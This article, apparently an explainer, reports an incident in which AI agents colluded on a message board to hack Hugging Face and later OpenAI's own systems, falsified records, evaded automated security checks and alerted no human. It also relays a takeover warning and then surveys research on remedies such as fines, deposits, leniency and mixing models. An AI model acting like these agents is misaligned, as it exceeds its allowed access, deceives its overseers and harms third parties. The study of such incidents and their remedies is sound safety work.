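### Agents that refused

At least one agent concluded that another agent was engaged in malicious activity that it should avoid. OpenAI quotes others that declined to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." These agents had access to the same board as those that joined, so ease of coordination alone didn't determine what an agent did.

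Refusals were rare, however. Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined anyway. One cited both the incentive and the influence of the board, giving its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". Others objected only to particular actions. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. The agent that vetoed it had itself found the Hugging Face login details and the first way into the company's systems.

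No agent alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, some saw no way to do it, and some took their concerns to the board instead.

### Was it collusion against the overseer?

The agents worked together against their instructions and harmed a third party, so the incident is collusion as *Colosseum* uses the term. It fits the formal definition of Foxabbott and colleagues less well, because that definition requires the colluders to gain, and according to OpenAI the effort did not improve the agents' scores. The agents cooperated for a reward they wrongly believed they could get, so an overseer who looked only at the real payoffs would not have seen the incentive.

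The agents also spent more effort on deceiving the supposed scorer than on deceiving people. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely about hiding from humans. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined. All the cases they found were small tests. A person reading the records would still have seen false entries, no matter whom the agents meant to fool.

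### What the investigators could not check

The investigation covered only part of what happened. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from that week. The investigation excluded the earlier message boards in training and the agents' later break-ins into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

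The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had shut down and closed to its own researchers too. Their first records covered only about 30% of the activity in the attack. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they eventually had records from about 1,300 agents, covering a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They didn't discover that agents had successfully falsified entries until the third visit, so a shorter investigation would have missed this.

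The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, with about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied, but couldn't rule this out. The motive table and many of the accounts of individual agents depend on this analysis.

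These limits matter most for explaining why the agents helped each other. The Decoder reports that, before the investigation, METR said a full inquiry would need to run the models involved and examine their training data. METR also wanted tests that remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. Such a test could compare the research model with a version trained without multi-agent tasks. If that version also found partners but stopped helping once its own task was hopeless, the research model's habit of helping probably came from its multi-agent training. The investigators did not run such a test.

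OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

Critics argued that an investigation on these terms shouldn't count as independent, because OpenAI set the questions, could edit the result and could refuse access next time. Some wanted the law to require outside access after serious incidents. Others pointed out that OpenAI had provided much more data when the investigators asked. Given the terms, the absence of a subject from the report is weak evidence that nothing happened. There is less reason to doubt the behaviour the report does describe, because most of it is embarrassing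 to OpenAI.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a much more alarming assessment in a personal post. Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company's systems.

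The record supports Cotra's concern about how well agents can organise. It is weaker evidence of whether they would want to take control, because these agents were trying to pass a test and mostly ignored the people who might have stopped them. Cotra replied that the agents could easily have hidden from people if they had tried.

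## Which remedies act on which mechanism?

If OpenAI had closed the message board during the attack on Hugging Face, its agents might well have built another, since they had replaced an earlier one within two days of losing it. Closing the board would have made coordination harder without removing the agents' reason to coordinate. Removing the impossible tasks would have weakened that reason, because OpenAI's models had never solved most of the tasks the agents discussed.

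Other remedies also differ in what they change, and so in when they are likely to fail:

| Remedy | What it changes | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on messages | Coordination cost | Each agent gains from the act whatever the other does |
| Mixing different models | Coordination cost | The models make the same choices by default |
| Memory resets | Coordination cost, learned habits | Fresh agents would collude too |
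| Fines | Payoffs | Agents expect to escape them or have nothing to lose |
| Deposits and rewards for reporting | Payoffs | Agents care about their partners, or nobody can check a report |
| Separate objectives | Payoffs | Agents can still gain from a deal |
| Repairing a rule that nobody can follow | Neither | Agents had another reason to break it |

Repairing the rule worked in Cahyono's code-checking game, where a wider channel let agents follow the rule and still earn their reward. A designer who assumed that messages caused the collusion would have narrowed the channel.

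### A ban and a fine

The easiest remedy to apply is a ban written into the agents' instructions. It changes neither the payoffs nor the agents' ability to coordinate, so it works only if the model obeys. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written ban with an enforced penalty.

In the study's market, two firms make the same two products, and each firm is cheaper at making one of them. Every round, the firms choose how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. They can't exchange messages, but they can divide the market if each leaves one product to the other. With the costs and demand from the experiment that the study replicates, the price would be about 63 if the firms competed, and each would earn about 1,444 per round. If they divided the market, the price would be 70 and each would earn 1,800.

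The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. In one, the firms had no rule. In another, their prompts contained a fixed ban on collusion. In the third, a program warned firms that showed signs of dividing the market and then fined them 35% of the round's profit, rising to 75% and 100% for repeated violations. It could also suspend a firm, and firms that stopped colluding could return to good standing. The researchers scored each run from 0 for no evidence of collusion to 4 for severe collusion:

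| | No rule | Ban in the prompt | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| *Average score by model* | | | |
| Two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Two firms with different models | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

The ban seemed to reduce collusion with Grok and increase it with GPT-5 Mini, although with 15 runs per model, chance could explain part of both changes. Penalties lowered the score for all three models and all three mixed pairs. The researchers explain that a ban doesn't bind agents that are trying to maximise profit. In the example above, obeying it would have cost each firm about 356 per round, and there was no fine for disobeying. A 35% fine on 1,800 is 630, so a firm that expected a fine in more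 than about 56% of rounds would be better off not colluding.

It is less certain that the fines themselves made the difference. Every round, the firms under enforcement also received a notice about their status, the penalties and how to recover, which gave them much more information than the ban did. In Cahyono's experiment, an explanation of the penalty changed GPT-6-Luna's behaviour more than the lost points did. The program also based its penalties on much the same measures as the researchers' score, so firms could have improved that score without competing harder. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for part of that drop.

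### A penalty that nobody announces

A smaller experiment tested warnings and unexplained penalties separately. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, placed two sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 in the market that Fish and colleagues had used, with the same "profit" and "undercutting" prompts. Some sellers read a warning that the market was monitored. Others lost part of their profit when prices stayed above the competitive level, without being told why, and a search of their written plans found no clear sign that they had worked out the reason. In another version, a third seller charged random prices centred on the old competitive price.

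The figures show how far prices rose towards the monopoly level, with 0 for the competitive price and 1 for the monopoly price:

| | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Unexplained penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

With the profit prompt, the unexplained penalty brought prices almost down to the competitive level, which suggests that changing payoffs can work without any message. The warning also helped here, whereas the ban did not help with GPT-5 Mini. Each figure comes from only seven runs with one model, so more data could change whether the warning or the penalty ranks higher.

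The third seller had the largest effect, but it changed more than coordination. It also took customers from the other two and lowered the competitive price from 1.47 to about 1.38. The figures in the last row account for the lower competitive price, and both language-model sellers still priced too low to maximize their own profits. Garra notes that prices below the competitive level aren't necessarily what a regulator wants.

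The penalty was based on a 2005 model of cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington. It grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, like damages owed to customers. In Harrington's model, a fixed fine has no effect on the price a cartel eventually settles on, because the fine is the same however much the cartel overcharges. Damages lower that price, and they lower it more when detection is more likely.

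### How large does a penalty have to be?

According to *Institutional AI*, a penalty deters collusion if its size multiplied by the chance of imposing it is at least the extra profit from colluding. In the earlier example, collusion earns 3 per round and competition earns 1, so the extra profit is 2. If the overseer catches colluders in a quarter of rounds, the penalty must be at least 8.

Much less may be enough, because colluders also have to resist betraying each other. Suppose agents risk a penalty only in rounds when both collude, and let $f$ be the expected penalty in such a round. The patience threshold rises from 0.5 to

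$$\frac{5-(3-f)}{5-1} = \frac{2+f}{4}.$$

Agents with a discount factor of 0.55 can no longer sustain collusion once $f$ exceeds 0.2, which requires a penalty just above 0.8 at the same one-in-four chance of detection. The full penalty of 8, about ten times larger, is necessary only for agents that value the future almost as much as the present. A small fine can therefore break up collusion that was already fragile, but not collusion that rests on an individual incentive.

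### Deposits that reward the informer

An overseer can also pay agents to expose each other. Tirole's principal had to fund such rewards itself, but *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking the money from the colluders. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins the system. The first agent to report a collusive plan before it does damage receives the deposits of the others involved. An agent that makes a false report loses a deposit of its own.

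The deposit has to be large enough that reporting pays better than colluding. Suppose all the work in a system yields a profit of 10,000 and a group of colluders takes all of it:

| Colluders | Each earns by colluding | Deposits an informer receives | Smallest deposit that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 4 | 500 |

Larger groups are easier to break up because each member earns less from the scheme and can claim more deposits.

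Liu and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with ten agents. With no deposit, agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 always colluded. A deposit of 1,000, ten times the reward for a task, reduced collusion to 0% with Gemini but only to 63% with DeepSeek, which needed 2,000 to reach 0%. These figures come from models set to give their most likely answer. When the models' choices were more random, bringing collusion close to zero with all three took a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000.

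Agents also reported less when others could find out who had reported. Without anonymity, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%. Removing the reward but keeping the deposit raised GPT-5.4's rate from 53% to 67% at a deposit of 500. Without the reward, DeepSeek's rate also rose again at very large deposits, reaching 53% at 4,000. A purely self-interested agent's payoffs don't explain this rise.

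The scheme works only if the system's manager is honest and can tell true reports from false ones. Checking reports may be the hardest part when they come from language models that describe flaws or plots in fluent detail. Liu and colleagues also assume that agents are rational and care about their earnings.

### Can an AI agent want leniency?

Competition authorities have long used a similar remedy, called leniency. The first cartel member to confess escapes punishment, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. Idowu and colleagues report that the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing the European truck cartel.

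The model of repeated play shows what this worry does. With a discount factor of 0.55 and a collusive payoff of 4, an agent needed to be 27% confident in its partner. Suppose a partner that defects also confesses, which costs the agent it betrays a fine of 5. The loss from misplaced trust rises from 1 to 6, and the confidence needed rises to

$$\frac{6}{2.67+6} \approx 69\%.$$

Leniency doesn't change the patience threshold, so it works by making it riskier for agents to trust each other. Agents that can reassure each other may still collude. In Andres's experiment, most students cooperated after a chat, even when they stood to lose a lot if their trust was misplaced.

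Idowu and colleagues also describe a version that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing algorithms, which needs no confession. A platform promises to compensate the first seller that cuts its price for any revenue it loses if the others retaliate. Retaliation would then no longer deter undercutting, so prices should fall at once and the platform should never have to pay. The promise would do nothing about sellers that charge high prices because they have never learned that undercutting is profitable.

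Leniency depends on a colluder having something to lose later. A truck manufacturer will still exist when the fine arrives, but a developer can reset an agent, copy it or release a slightly altered version under a new name. Idowu and colleagues point out that the threat of punishment loses its force unless identities are stable. An agent that stops running when its task ends has little use for immunity from a future fine. A deposit avoids part of this problem because the overseer already holds the money. If the deposit is forfeited, the loss falls on the company that paid it, which has lasting interests and can choose or train its agents accordingly.

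Agents may nevertheless respond to penalties within a task. Liu's agents reacted to deposits, and GPT-5.6 Sol followed the payoffs closely in Malenfant's experiment. But an agent that cares about its partner may refuse to confess even when confessing would benefit it. Suppose two colluders each face a 10% chance of a fine of 20, for an expected loss of 2. If one confesses, it avoids that loss but raises its partner's expected loss by 18. It would stay silent if it valued its partner's losses at more than a ninth of its own. The agents that gave up their own runs to help others in the Hugging Face incident may have cared at least that much.

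A Q-learning seller may have nothing to confess, because its table may contain nothing that corresponds to knowing about a cartel. Language models can answer questions, and the colluding GPT-6-Luna agents told Cahyono's auditor the truth without a reward. Asking such agents directly may therefore be worth trying before offering them rewards to inform.

### One seller that won't play along

Collusion can also fail because one participant stops colluding. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies a market where $N$ sellers offer the same product, production costs nothing, and the cheapest seller gets every sale. Customers pay at most 1. AI agents keep the price at 1 until one company starts setting its prices by hand. The paper assumes this company follows a no-regret strategy, so in the long run it earns about as much as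 it would have with the best fixed price.

If the company was earning no more than the typical seller, the price falls to roughly $(1+\ln N)/N$ in the worst case for customers:

| Sellers | Price after one switches |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

To see why, suppose ten sellers share the market equally, so each earns 0.1 per round. They can collude only if none of them could earn more by switching strategy, so the others must respond to a switch by holding the switcher to about 0.1. But a seller who switches to a no-regret strategy always captures a substantial share of the market's revenue. If that share is worth only about 0.1, total revenue must be low, and so must the price.

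If several sellers switch, the price falls faster, regardless of which sellers they are. It is at most about 0.41 when three switch and about 0.09 when five do. Switching doesn't change the profit from any combination of prices, so this remedy works by making coordination harder, as replacing a trained partner did in Eschenbaum's experiment.

The result has two exceptions. The price can stay near 1 if the seller that switches was the most profitable one, because the others may have been restraining each other more than they restrained that seller. It can also stay near 1 if the AI agents notice the switch and adopt new strategies that account for it. Language models may be able to do this, so Collina and colleagues' main result probably applies better to fixed algorithms.

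With only two sellers, one independent participant does little to lower prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found that a seller can keep prices high against a no-regret rival. In response, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes that a regulator hold both sellers to a stricter version of the no-regret standard. If both meet it, prices can't stay above the competitive level.

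Mixing models is a weaker way to introduce an outsider. The mixed pairs in *Institutional AI* colluded about as much as the pairs of copies, with average scores of 3.22 and 2.98 when there was no rule. Keppo and colleagues reduced collusion more by pairing a language model with a Q-learner, so the outsider may need to be a different kind of algorithm, not just a model from a different developer.

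### Training agents to want something else

Developers can also change how agents value outcomes. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on examples from simple economic games. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own payoff. The "moral" version also learned to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

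In a pricing game with a prompt that favoured collusion, ordinary GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price. The rational version charged less, and the moral version charged the least, though still more than the competitive price. When the prompt favoured competition, the rational version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged well below it.

It isn't obvious why the moral training lowered prices. The two sellers together do best when both charge the monopoly price, so if "everyone" means only the sellers, following the moral rule could have meant forming a cartel. The model may have taken customers into account, or it may have learned something less specific from the training games. A developer would have to test such an agent in each new setting instead of inferring its behaviour from the objective.

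### What the restrictions cost

The communication channels and shared rewards that make collusion possible also make teams of agents useful. In Cao's negotiation game, agents with a shared reward obtained more in total than agents with separate rewards.

Limiting messages has a similar drawback. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) for Australia's industry department. This guide to deploying agents recommends that they exchange fixed forms instead of free text, which leaves them fewer ways to agree to collude. But it also describes two agents that fill in such a form for a coffee order, with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier reads 18 crates on 3 July. With free text, either agent could have asked what the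 other meant. With fixed forms, the companies have to agree in advance on what every field means.

Remedies can also interfere with each other. Idowu and colleagues warn that limits on communication may prevent agents from reporting collusion, and that harsh penalties may make them avoid legitimate cooperation. An overseer could reduce these problems by restricting only the agents that check each other. Two agents that write code together could keep their communication channel and shared reward, while the reviewer communicates through a form and is rewarded for accurate reports.

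### Who can apply them?

A company that runs all the agents in a system can make such changes itself. In a marketplace where agents from several companies meet, each company controls only its own. Reid and colleagues point out that collusion there differs from most other failures because the companies whose agents collude usually profit at their customers' expense. A company therefore has little reason to restrict its own agents, so the marketplace has to require every company to do so.

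Automated systems already work in markets like these. Retailers use software from companies such as Revionics to change prices many times a day in response to competitors, and Tesla's Autobidder software bids in the electricity market for a large battery in South Australia. A marketplace can make its terms binding on every participant, and could collect deposits or suspend sellers. On the open internet, agents may have no common authority over them, in which case nobody can hold a deposit or enforce a fine.
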